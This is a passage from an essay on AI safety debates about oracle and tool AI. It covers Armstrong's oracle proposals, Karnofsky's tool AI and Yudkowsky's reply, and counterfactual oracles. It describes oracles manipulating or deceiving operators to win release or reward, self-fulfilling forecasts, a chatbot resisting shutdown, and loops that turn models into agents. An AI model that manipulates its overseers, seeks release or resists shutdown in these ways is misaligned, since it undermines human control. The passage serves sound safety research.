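A team that cares only about its own success does better by skipping the checks, whatever its rival does. If both teams skip them, each has a 40 per cent chance of success instead of 47.5 per cent, and the risk of disaster rises from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. The figures are invented, and teams that also cared about a disaster caused by their rival would be more careful. But an oracle is supposed to be easier to make safe, and a group that believes this may run fewer checks.

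### What people might owe the oracle

Armstrong and colleagues also considered that an oracle might have moral standing. If it has experiences and interests, the measures that protect people from it need a justification. Locking it up could be imprisonment, and resetting it after each answer could be something like killing it repeatedly. Using an oracle to predict people's behavior raises a similar question, since it may model them in enough detail to create the conscious simulations that had troubled Yudkowsky.

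An oracle might not suffer from what makes a human prisoner suffer. People want freedom and fear death for evolutionary reasons. An oracle could have quite different wishes and might not mind being reset. Its builders could even design it to like its situation, though many people would find a contented slave no better than an unhappy one. If the worry is sound, it strengthens the case for using utility indifference instead of resets, because an indifferent oracle could keep its memory. The operators would then also have a duty to find out what the oracle wants, and they would have to ask it, knowing that it might have reasons to mislead them.

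An oracle may deceive its operators, and they may misuse it, so it is far from the simple, safe device that people had kept proposing to Yudkowsky. LessWrong describes the paper as concluding that oracles are probably safer than AIs with full freedom to act. Armstrong and colleagues were a little more guarded in their own summary, writing that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but remains potentially dangerous.

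## Armstrong's argument that an oracle is easier to make safe

Armstrong had already made a bolder case for oracles in a LessWrong post, *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI, in a nutshell*. The post is dated 3 December 2011, nearly six months before the journal accepted the paper and ten days before Muehlhauser published his first list of open problems.

The post is a short comic dialogue. On a television programme about moral problems "as seen by dead people", a moderator asks Hitler and Gandhi what they would want a general superintelligence to do. Hitler wants it to kill the Jews, humble France and crush communism. Gandhi wants Indian independence, an end to the caste system and peace between religions. Both lists trail off into a long string of "and". Then the moderator asks what they would want from a superintelligent oracle, and they answer together: "Stay inside the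 box and answer questions accurately."

### One order from two enemies

Armstrong left his readers to work out the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. A general AI acts on the world by itself, so its goal has to say what a good world is.
2. People disagree about that, and any full answer is very long.
3. What people want from an oracle fits into one sentence, and people who agree on nothing else would choose the same sentence.
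4. Programmers can therefore specify an oracle without a theory of the good, which makes it easier to get right.

One reader noticed that the third step also works for other machines. Hitler and Gandhi would both be happy with "Obey my commands", which is just as short and no less specific. Armstrong replied that this order defines a genie but not a safe one. His own sentence likewise defines an oracle without making it safe. The two men's agreement shows that an order doesn't favour either man's values, but such an order, like one to maximise paperclips, can still get everyone killed.

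The argument does remove one difficulty, since nobody has to decide whose idea of a good world goes into the machine, but someone still has to define "accurately". In 2015 Armstrong suggested giving an oracle the goal of leaving people with more accurate beliefs and almost unchanged values. An unreadable list of atoms would then score badly because it wouldn't improve anyone's beliefs, and an answer that won its reader over to the oracle's cause would score badly because it would change the reader's values. But the oracle would have to tell a person's beliefs from his values, as Yudkowsky's AI had to do for the man who mistook bleach for water, so defining "accurately" brings back part of the CEV problem.

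### Whose questions should it answer?

Another reader rewrote the end of the dialogue so that the oracle must answer all questions except how to let it out to kill all the Jews, how to engineer a bioweapon that kills all the Jews, how to take over the world in order to kill all the Jews, and so on. Armstrong answered that each man would want the other's oracle to refuse certain questions, but that both would want much the same from their own. The reader pointed out that the post's title was about safety, and asked whose questions would be safe to answer.

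Armstrong's reply preserves the agreement between Gandhi and Hitler only if each has his own oracle. If they shared one, they would need to negotiate a list of forbidden topics, and their old disagreements would return. With separate oracles, Gandhi has to live in a world where Hitler can get an accurate answer to anything. Somebody suggested having people censor questions before the oracle sees them, but admitted that a villain might learn to phrase his question to get past the censors, or might find a destructive use for an answer given to someone else.

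One defender of oracles thought it an advantage that each side could have its own machine. Enemies could cooperate on making an oracle safe, he argued, because each would only want a copy, whereas each side building a Friendly AI would want to pull the design in its own direction. Any three-quarters of the owners could then restrain the other quarter, much as nuclear powers have deterred one another. He also argued that a virus capable of killing everyone would be hard to make if the defenders had oracles too, though he thought one that killed 75 per cent might be feasible at some stage. Another reader objected that the Cold War is a very small sample for conclusions about deterrence.

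The defender was right that the two sides would have less to fight over while designing the machine, but his hope for what happens afterwards depends on defence being about as easy as attack. If an oracle can design a weapon in a day and people need a year to manufacture the cure, owning an oracle doesn't help the victims much. Others who took oracles seriously disagreed with him about the effect of having several oracles. In a later discussion, one participant claimed that everyone doing useful work on the subject knew that the world would end if several organisations had an oracle for long. He thought the real question was whether people who had the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world. Another participant replied that he couldn't find this condition in the main papers on confining AI, which gave the impression that containment would be enough.

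Leaving all the acting to people also adds less safety than one might expect. A reader of Armstrong's post remarked that people build an oracle in order to affect the world. The reader thought that inserting a human, a "super-unintelligent component", between the machine and the world was unlikely to make it safer.

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong conceded that people can fall into an oracle's traps or come to depend on it. But he called oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". A general AI can print text, so it can do everything an oracle can, and removing some of the options of a machine with bad goals does not make it more dangerous. This argument is convincing if the two machines have the same goals and equally careful owners. But real owners may be less careful with a machine that only talks, and may ask it for things they would never let a robot do unsupervised.

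Armstrong still worried about manipulation, and this objection still applies to an ordinary oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) wrote in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world through the content of their answers, and that very intelligent ones might be good at it.

### Looking for a safe question

Even a well-meaning owner has to know what to ask an oracle. In one reader's example, a paperclip manufacturer asks how to make paperclips, and the oracle shows him designs for a paperclip maximiser. He then asks for a method he would be willing to use, and it shows him designs for a paperclip maximiser that looks innocuous. The reader concluded that anyone who could get an answer that didn't involve such a machine had "pretty much solved" Friendly AI.

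The manufacturer's second question fails for the same reason Fred picked the wrong box. The manufacturer is willing to build the machine because he doesn't know what it will do. He could ask for a method he would still accept if he knew everything it would lead to, but then the oracle must predict what a better-informed version of him would say, which is the starting point of CEV. The reader's conclusion still goes too far, because the oracle can avoid a disaster in the factory without knowing what the manufacturer would think after fifty years of moral growth. He could also ask a much narrower question, such as which of two kinds of wire breaks less often when he bends it. Armstrong accepted that people might end up with a limited oracle that could answer only easy or fully specified questions.

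The following month, in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, Armstrong (2012) asked for suggestions on FHI's behalf. One reader made the task more precise by imagining that people have proved that the machine can't leave its box and that only its answers get out, but don't know whether it is honest or shares their interests.

One reader thought that asking an oracle "What is 1 + 1?" must be safe. James Miller replied that the oracle might devote all the resources it could get to looking for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. The reader answered that nobody would want to build a machine that pursued certainty that far, and that a sensibly designed one would stop once it had a good enough answer. That may be true, but then the safety comes from the machine's design and has little to do with the question.

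Another reader, novalis, wanted to attach a limit to each question, for example a total of 100 kilowatt-hours of energy, about what the battery of a large electric car holds. Armstrong replied that one can reorganise a lot of the world with that much energy, or create a new entity that does the work and brings back the answer. The limit is also less exact than it sounds, because any action eventually influences more energy than that. If the oracle prints an argument that persuades somebody to build it a power station, the printing itself uses almost no energy. A rule that counted the power station against the limit would have to count every other consequence of the oracle's answers too, and the oracle could then never answer anything.

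Several people preferred to test the oracle. One suggested mixing in questions to which people already know the answers, so that the oracle can't tell a test from a real request. This would catch a careless liar, but a superintelligence could probably guess that nobody knows a cure for cancer, and lie only on questions of that kind. Others would ask only questions whose answers people can check, and would require a proof that a computer can verify. This works well in mathematics, where checking a proof is often far easier than finding one, but not for a new drug or an economic policy, which don't come with proofs.

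Checking by asking further questions can itself be dangerous. A commenter on the December post imagined asking the oracle how to carry out its plan. In his example, the oracle tells him to send a gene sequence to a university laboratory with a "strangely compelling argument", which he reads because it is part of the answer.

Another idea was to ask the oracle about dangers it shares with its owners, such as an alien civilisation that might destroy the planet. The oracle will probably need to survive to get whatever it wants, so it has a reason to help. The person who proposed this recognised that it could fail, because the oracle might give people the power to protect only the oracle.

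Wei Dai thought Armstrong had asked a bad question. In his view, the risk depends on the oracle's design, its utility function, the knowledge people give it, the measures that confine it, the questions, and what people do with the answers. These factors interact, so a question that is safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. For example, asking for a cancer drug is fairly safe if laboratories will test the drug for years, but much less safe if a desperate patient will take it the same evening. This is a serious problem for the December post, because Hitler and Gandhi's sentence covers how the machine should behave but not what its owners should ask or do. Armstrong kept looking for good questions, and in July 2019 he offered $1,000 for them.

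### Asking an oracle how to build a Friendly AI

Another member, FAWS, asked why it mattered whether an oracle could be safe. FAWS argued that one oracle that doesn't destroy the world won't stop somebody else from building an unfriendly AI, and that even an answer from the oracle that saved a few million lives would be unimportant by comparison. FAWS thought the questions that mattered were how to stop unfriendly AI and how to build a Friendly one.

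Armstrong, like Bostrom in 2005, wanted to use an oracle for that purpose. When a critic told him that an oracle should be a last resort, he replied that he would agree if there were infinite time, but that he saw little chance of solving Friendly AI before disaster struck. He considered this his main disagreement with the Singularity Institute.

Armstrong explained elsewhere that if Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed on how to build a Friendly AI, he would expect their design to work, but he didn't expect them to agree. He thought they were more likely to agree on a proper oracle, though it was less likely to be safe. A reader was puzzled that a method less likely to work could be the better bet. Someone else compared the choice to making a sandwich for lunch, which he could do, even though an interstellar civilisation would be much better.

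Suppose researchers have a 2 per cent chance of finishing the theory of Friendly AI in time, and an AI built from it has a 90 per cent chance of working. The chance of success is then 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8 per cent. If they have a 30 per cent chance of designing an oracle in time, and it has a 20 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of getting a safe oracle is 6 per cent. The oracle plan is better only if a safe oracle is likely enough to lead to a good future. If it does so half the time, the plan's chance of success is 3 per cent, but if it does so one time in five, the chance is 1.2 per cent, which is lower than that of building Friendly AI directly.

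Critics thought that this would help very little, because an oracle able to answer the question would already contain most of the solution. One of them asked why, if an oracle can work out what people mean by "friendly" and report it correctly, an unconfined AI couldn't do the same and act on the result. A commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness* had similarly argued that a useful oracle must come closer to identifying the right goal than its builders can, but must not adopt that goal, or it would already be a Friendly AI. He thought it unrealistic to design a machine that finds the right goal and then doesn't adopt it.

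Another reader of Armstrong's post answered that an AI may not care what anyone means. This reply fails to defend the plan, because an oracle has to care enough to give an honest answer. But the critics overlook the difference between reporting an answer and acting on it. An oracle that wants to describe a Friendly AI accurately doesn't have to want what a Friendly AI would want, just as a historian can describe a medieval monk's wishes without sharing them. People can also read the description before anybody builds anything. Armstrong relied on this, arguing that people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them.

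That advantage lasts only until they switch the new AI on. Before then, they would have to find the errors in a design that they had been unable to produce themselves. One reader of the January post recommended asking for a proof of friendliness, in English and in a form that a computer can check. A proof would make the checking much easier, but a computer can only check that a program has some exactly defined property. Somebody must first define "friendly", which is what people wanted the oracle's help with.

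The definition also reintroduces the disagreement that the dialogue had avoided. As a reader pointed out, Hitler and Gandhi would still disagree once they used their oracle to help build a Friendly AI. Although they can give the oracle the same order, they will ask it for different futures. They could instead ask it to work out their CEV, but they would then have to agree on how it should extrapolate and combine their wishes. The plan therefore postpones the need for a theory of the good until people have better help in finding one.

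### Would it bring dangerous AI closer?

Wei Dai objected that the step from an oracle to an unfriendly AI looked short, while the path to a Friendly AI remained long because people would still have to solve ethics. Once the knowledge of how to build oracles spread, somebody would fail to contain one or deliberately turn it into a machine that acts on its own. The conversion might take very little work, since a programmer could write a loop that repeatedly asks the oracle what to do next and carries out the answer.

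Armstrong replied that he wasn't advocating that anyone build an oracle, only that projects that were going to build an advanced AI anyway should build an oracle first. He saw no drawback in persuading a dangerous project to do so. There would then be a period in which people could see that superintelligence was possible and were still alive to take safety seriously. They could also run experiments, whereas the direct route to Friendly AI relies on getting the theory right without testing it.

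Armstrong expected oracles to help most if AI improved at a medium speed. If it improved very fast, people would have no time to use the answers. If it improved slowly, they would have moved on from oracles before any AI became intelligent enough to be dangerous. Wei Dai thought that even in the medium-speed case, researchers should decide which experiments they need and build limited systems for those, since a machine that answers any question seemed unnecessarily dangerous for the purpose.

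Another participant worried that if AI developers heard that there were safety problems and that guidelines for oracles dealt with them, they might consider the matter settled. It would then be harder to argue that they shouldn't build the AI at all. Armstrong said that, in his experience, getting such people to admit that there might be safety issues was "over 90% of the battle". Both could be right, since the guidelines may make a developer who has never thought about the danger more careful, but give one who already has doubts a reason to continue.

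Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, took almost the opposite view of how short the step from oracle to agent is. He compared oracles with AIs that act in the world but hold back, for example by asking permission first. A rogue employee could easily delete the code that makes such an AI ask, then let it remake the world as he liked. If everybody stopped at oracles, the employee would face a technical barrier. Byrnes thought there were ways to build a safe oracle that would not also show people how to build a safe agent.

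The disagreement depends on what the oracle can do. If it only predicts what an observer would see next, turning it into an agent may take real research. But Armstrong's plan needs an oracle that can design a Friendly AI, and such an oracle could presumably also tell the rogue employee how to get past the barrier.

A more recent version of the plan does not use an oracle. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes it as developing an AI that is at least an expert in AI research, having it solve the alignment problem, and only then deploying a general AI. The hope is that research is a narrower task than everything a general AI might do, and gives an attacker less to exploit. The essay rejects the plan as a solution. The plan also drops one of Armstrong's precautions, because an AI that does research has to run programs and experiments, which he would have left to people.

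## Karnofsky's tool AI and the replies to it

Armstrong and most of his critics assumed that an oracle would have some goal and argued about how to keep that goal from doing harm. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, asked why software that answers questions should have a goal at all. A route planner finds good routes but has no goal of getting anybody to take them. If a far more powerful program could work the same way, its builders would not have to worry about its goals. Yudkowsky had argued four years earlier that a program can't find good answers without goals.

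### Finding an answer is a search

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think". He reasoned that good answers to hard questions are extremely rare among the possible answers, so a machine that finds them must somehow direct its search towards them.

Good answers can be rare, as in the search for a useful protein. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds possible at each place, can take 20¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹³⁰ forms. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10²⁶. To find a chain that stops a tumour growing, the machine has to select which chains to test, what further information about tumours to gather, and which methods of calculation to use. Yudkowsky called this "optimization pressure" and measured it by how small a target the machine can hit in a large space of possibilities.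 He expected the goal of answering questions to lead to other goals, such as acquiring information and improving the machine's own code.

He thought people miss this because answering a question feels effortless. A man who glances at his watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything. But he bought the watch with money he had earned, and he learned to turn his head by crawling around as a curious infant.

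The argument shows that a good oracle must search, but not that it must have preferences about the world outside its calculation. A chess program searches millions of positions for a strong move, yet it won't try to distract its opponent, because it compares only chess moves and judges them only by their results in the game. An oracle that designs medicines needs a much broader model of the world than a chess program, and it is less obvious that its search would stay so narrow.

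Yudkowsky had heard a proposal to give the AI infinite negative utility for affecting the world in any way except through its answers. He pointed out that a spinning hard drive has a tiny gravitational effect on objects outside the room, and that tiny effects can grow into large ones, as when a butterfly causes a hurricane. Every option would therefore carry some chance of a forbidden effect. Even if the chance is one in a million and a good answer is worth 10, the expected utility is 0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × (−∞) = −∞. Gibberish has the same expected utility, so the AI has no reason to prefer the good answer. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a silly version of the proposal, but a better one still has to define which effects count.

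### A route planner for everything

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and people kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute. He decided not to recommend it. He thought that even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that an AI was Friendly, switching it on would lead to disaster more than 90 per cent of the time, because nobody could have tested the theory first. He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. He had explained the idea by phone the year before to Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the Institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

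Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. It compares several routes, scores them by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. If the driver doesn't like that route, he can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool, and he described the difference between a tool and an agent as follows:

1. Both calculate which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, using an existing set of data, D.
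2. The tool then displays A, its likely effects, and other actions that score well. The agent carries out A.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write code to display the result without writing code to carry it out. Karnofsky believed that nearly all modern software allowed this. Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply list its best answers with a score for each.

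*Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of an AI asked to "prevent human suffering". The AI comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool would show both plans to its user, who could reject the first, while an agent would carry out whichever scored higher.

Karnofsky insisted that a tool AI was different from an oracle, although the two sound much alike. The discussions of oracles he had seen described either an unfriendly AI in a box or an AI whose utility function gave it the goal of being helpful. He thought that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed the first kind. A tool has no goal concerning what its reader does, and it differs from an oracle in which options the program compares.

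Suppose a driver can take a motorway in 40 minutes or a coast road in 55, and he prefers the coast. An oracle whose goal is to get him there quickly compares the reports it could print. If it prints an honest report, there is a 30 per cent chance that he takes the motorway, so his expected journey time is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 55 = 50.5 minutes. If a false warning of a landslide on the coast road raises that chance to 90 per cent, the expected time falls to 41.5 minutes, so the oracle prints the warning. A tool would compare the two roads, find that the motorway is faster and display both times, without calculating how the driver will react. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misunderstand a question and put the wrong option first, but he saw no reason for it to trick anyone.

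Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. He argued that a tool doesn't have to collect data itself, because it can take its data set D as fixed and display a suggestion that people collect more. It could also take part in self-improvement that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore the Institute's theories too, so the remedy was security measures against such people. He added that a tool might help so much with the theory of Friendly AI that all earlier work on it would become irrelevant.

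Muehlhauser, who read a draft, did not accept the argument about tools but conceded that the Institute had never answered it in clear writing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012) answered in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that "just make suggestions" was easy to say in English but very hard to turn into code. In the conversation with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the best one. Yudkowsky counted four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to understand the user's goal, one to predict consequences, one to plan without trying every possibility, and one to explain the plan.

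Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Programs of this kind take shortcuts, which affect the route they choose and may guarantee only that it is within some known factor of the best. Harder problems need better shortcuts. Anyone can predict exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a Rubik's Cube, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position within 20. People did this through original research and new code, and Yudkowsky argued that a tool would have to be capable of both to outdo them. Google Maps is therefore a poor guide to how such a tool would work internally, though a program can do research on the Rubik's Cube without wanting anything from its user.

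His stronger point is that people may be unable to follow or check a tool's explanations. If someone asks Deep Blue, the chess computer, why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can check by hand that the protein will fold as predicted, and people who come to rely on such answers are following instructions they don't understand.

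That can be fatal even if the program is not trying to deceive them. Suppose a city asks for the cheapest way to remove bacteria from its water, and P measures only cost and bacteria. The tool searches a million plans. Ten of them use a cheap chemical that causes cancer after twenty years, and these ten score higher than any harmless plan. An official who picked a plan at random would have a one in 100,000 chance of picking a deadly one. The tool puts a deadly one at the top of the list because it finds whatever scores well, including plans that score well only because P leaves something out.

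Karnofsky's tool would also display likely effects, so the official might see the cancer and choose another plan. But the tool would need a way to identify the effects he cares about. Armstrong's readers had found the same difficulty with oracles. In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky gave the example of a plan to free up computer storage by overwriting everybody's music. A program with no information that people value music might not display this effect.

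The tool needs this knowledge to plan as well as to explain. The programmers of a route planner can design it to account for drivers' concern with time and distance. But if a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, the program has to account for his wish to survive. He can refuse a lethal suggestion only if he can see that it is lethal.

Builders might try to solve the problem by telling the program to prefer plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks how to get rid of his disease cheaply. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and predicts that he will kill himself when he reads this. His suicide gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the report accurate.

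Karnofsky could fairly object that this program isn't a tool, because it picks its report for the effect on the reader. Yudkowsky would answer that a simple display can explain a route but not a cure for cancer, so the program would have to consider what its readers will and won't understand. Once it compares explanations by their effect on people, it has become an oracle of the kind Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Yudkowsky did not prove that this must happen. In the comments he said only that making a superhuman planner's thoughts readable without such reasoning "would at the least be hard".

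Yudkowsky also denied that giving advice is the natural way for software to work. Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People think of software as making suggestions because they notice the programs that do. The AI pioneers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not thought of tool AI as the obvious solution either, so Yudkowsky didn't think the Institute had been negligent not to discuss it. If tools did turn out to be best, he would want almost the same team to build one. He compared Karnofsky's doubts about this to thinking that an expert in selling oranges couldn't sell bananas.

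### Could AIXI run as a tool?

Karnofsky wanted something more exact to argue about, so he used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Hutter had specified it so clearly that, according to Yudkowsky, he came to agree that it would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Karnofsky suggested using an efficient approximation of AIXI like this:

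1. A program calculates the best policy by AIXI's formula and prints it in readable form. It also answers questions about the policy's effects, using fixed methods that don't maximise anything.
2. People study the policy. If it looks destructive, they change the goal or another part of the program and run it again.
3. Once they are satisfied, they carry out the policy by other means.
4. After enough successes, they may automate more of the process.

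He thought this would be better than working out a theory of Friendliness in advance, because people could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not do even the first step. AIXI makes predictions by combining an enormous number of programs, each of which predicts AIXI's next sensory input as a string of ones and zeros. One program might model the world as atoms and another as giant moving paperclips, and nobody could tell which program did which. AIXI's formula can therefore rate only its sensory input, such as a reward signal, and not what happens in the outside world. He gave the example of Conway's Game of Life, where a glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. Nobody knew how to give an AIXI-like program the goal of making gliders without first telling it what that world is made of. Printing out AIXI's plans would not help either, because they are bare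 signals to its motors, with no description attached.

Karnofsky explained that he didn't consider AIXI a promising design and had chosen it only because it was precise. He added that Google Maps has a similar problem, since its inputs are limited and he couldn't make sense of its raw calculations, but its programmers had still built a map he could read. Yudkowsky thought a better comparison was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be much harder to explain. He planned to keep parts of his own AI readable, and guessed that this might account for 30 per cent of the difficulty of building it.

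Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team had built good ways to inspect their algorithms. He asked for examples of existing software that people couldn't develop through testing and had to prove safe first. A commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation. Another added that an encryption scheme may fail even after a hundred researchers have checked its proof, for example because an attacker can learn the secret key by measuring how long the computer takes. These cases count somewhat against both men, since they show that neither testing nor proof is always enough.

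The exchange shows that AIXI would make a very poor tool, but it doesn't settle whether a tool is possible, because Yudkowsky said he didn't mean that other designs would all have the same faults. Whatever the design, the last step of Karnofsky's proposal eventually produces an agent, because people let the program do more by itself if the policies keep turning out well. They would at least have tested it first, though only on policies they could evaluate.

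Karnofsky later took the dangers of AI much more seriously. In 2012 he had guessed that experts were unconcerned for good reasons, and that the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of those reasons. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he then worked, Karnofsky (2016) described how getting to know the field had changed his view. He gave up his guess about the experts, but that doesn't mean he decided tools wouldn't work.

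### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern Branwen, the writer who had reconstructed Sobel's argument, thought that even if people could build tool AIs, agents would outcompete them. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, quotes his claim that tools will be "less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable". Branwen argued that every problem is a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a system learns by acting and seeing how well it did. An agent can also "meta-learn", or get better at learning.

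A hypothetical experiment shows the advantage of an agent that can choose each test based on earlier results. Somebody wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,024 degrees, at which a new plastic melts. The agent tests the middle of the range, sees which half contains the melting point, and repeats this with that half. After ten tests, it has narrowed the answer to a range of one degree. A tool that is given the results of ten tests spread evenly over the full range can narrow the answer only to a range of about 93 degrees.

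Karnofsky's tool could do as well as the agent if it suggested each new test and a person carried it out. But if a test takes a minute and the person takes an hour to get round to each one, ten tests take about ten hours with the tool and ten minutes with the agent. That delay would be a nuisance in a laboratory and would make the tool worthless in high-speed trading. A hard calculation also involves a huge number of choices about what to work out next, too many for a person to approve one at a time, so the tool has to make them itself, as Yudkowsky had said of the oracle in *Dreams of Friendliness*.

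Branwen didn't think tools would be very safe either. A commenter under West's post quotes his warnings that people will check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that building the tool might require another AI that is itself dangerous. He also warned that the planning process inside a tool might develop dangerous subgoals and pursue them. He considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

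### From predicting text to acting

A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Repeatedly picking a likely continuation and adding it to the text can produce an essay, a computer program or an answer to a question. The early models only displayed text for people to use, so they were tools in Karnofsky's sense, at least as far as action goes.

It takes little work to turn such a model into an agent. A programmer adds a list of commands to the text, such as searching the web or running code. When the model produces one of these commands, another program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Wei Dai had predicted this kind of loop for oracles in his argument with Armstrong.

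In April 2023, when developers were just starting to do this, West asked whether anybody could now judge the predictions of 2012. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the models were much more general than supporters of tool AI had expected, but also "extremely non-agentic". He would have expected so much ability to require agency. Another reader, Habryka, disagreed that the models were so non-agentic, arguing that they were predicting human beings, who have plenty of goals, and that a chatbot called Sydney had tried to talk people out of shutting it down. Daniel Kokotajlo expected the industry to end up with the kind of agents the Institute had worried about. He would count himself as very wrong if the best systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years and nobody had agreed to hold them back.

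In the LessWrong thread *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative models. But the reader thought Branwen was winning in the end, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could to make money.

By 2026 the leading developers were deploying language models as agents that browse the web, write and run programs, and carry out long series of steps. Kokotajlo's five years weren't up, but the industry had clearly gone beyond autocomplete. So Branwen was right about incentives, and Karnofsky was wrong to expect AI to remain a tool by default. Karnofsky had considered that programmers might build agents out of a greedy wish for power. They didn't need that motive, because many customers would rather have a finished program than a list of suggestions for writing one.

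Developers let their models act because it was useful, but this doesn't show that models confined to displaying text couldn't have done the same work. The chatbots of 2023 are some evidence for Karnofsky's view, since they could do well on a law school entrance test while showing little sign of pursuing goals of their own. Some researchers still hope to build a powerful system that only explains and predicts, as in the Scientist AI proposal.

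The chatbots also understood what people want better than Yudkowsky's reply suggested. A reader in the LessWrong thread recalled MIRI's story of a magic broom that floods the room because its only goal is to make sure a cauldron is full. The reader expected that a robot running a language model would fill the cauldron and stop, much as ChatGPT usually takes requests in the ordinary sense. Someone else said the model learns this in training, by imitating how people use language. This makes one of Yudkowsky's four missing parts look less mysterious, at least for everyday requests, but it doesn't help anyone check a plan that no human understands.

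These chatbots also lacked the transparency Karnofsky had described. He wanted a program that lists its options, shows the score of each and explains how it calculated that score. A language model produces an answer by a calculation that people can't easily read, and if asked for its reasons it produces more text. That text may be misleading even though nobody programmed the model to maximise anything, because the model has learned from the writing of people who sometimes lie. Another reader in the thread thought that a tool with an explicit goal would in some ways be easier to predict.

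One of West's readers thought the distinction between tools and agents hardly mattered for safety. He argued that a plan that reliably changes the world in a particular way has to aim at something, and that people will carry it out if the machine can't. He was right that people would do this, and they had already been quick to connect language models to the internet. But if a plan needs approval, someone who sees what is wrong with it can still refuse it. A company that sells agents has removed that chance wherever its customers find it inconvenient. Kokotajlo concluded that people would have to coordinate to avoid building agents, since a company that kept its best model as a tool would otherwise lose business to one that did not.

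## Oracles designed to gain nothing by influencing people

Some forecasts change the thing they describe. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can therefore earn its reward by making a prediction that causes its own outcome. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several rewards and training methods that would remove this incentive.

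### A forecast that makes itself true

Here is an invented example. Investors ask an oracle for next month's price of a share. If nobody reads the forecast, the price will be 70. If the oracle publishes a forecast *p*, investors react to it, and the price becomes

price = 40 + 0.6*p*

The oracle loses points equal to the square of its error:

| Published forecast | Resulting price | Points lost |
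|---|---|---|
| 70 | 82 | 144 |
| 82 | 89.2 | about 52 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The oracle publishes 100. Anyone who checks its record will find it perfect, although the price is 100 only because the oracle predicted it. The oracle didn't have to lie or dislike the investors to cause this.

Economists and statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what he believes. Most work on such rules assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption. In the share example the forecast does affect the outcome, and the squared error no longer leads the oracle to the answer the investors wanted.

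### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that the oracle maximises its reward, that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle gives an answer that gets it released.

Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

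1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as the price of the share, F.
2. The oracle produces its answer, *o*.
3. With a small probability, a random device hides the answer from everyone. They call this event an erasure, E.
4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real price, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward. Nobody ever reads the answer.
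5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, *o*)

where S is a proper scoring rule and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the device erases one answer in a hundred. In that one case the price will be 70, so a forecast of 100 loses 900 points and a forecast of 70 loses none. In the other 99 cases every answer earns zero, including the one that would get the oracle released. The oracle therefore says 70. In general it reports the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. Armstrong's earlier idea of utility indifference aimed at much the same behaviour, but it required programmers to find and correct the AI's utility function, whereas here they only need to control when the reward arrives.

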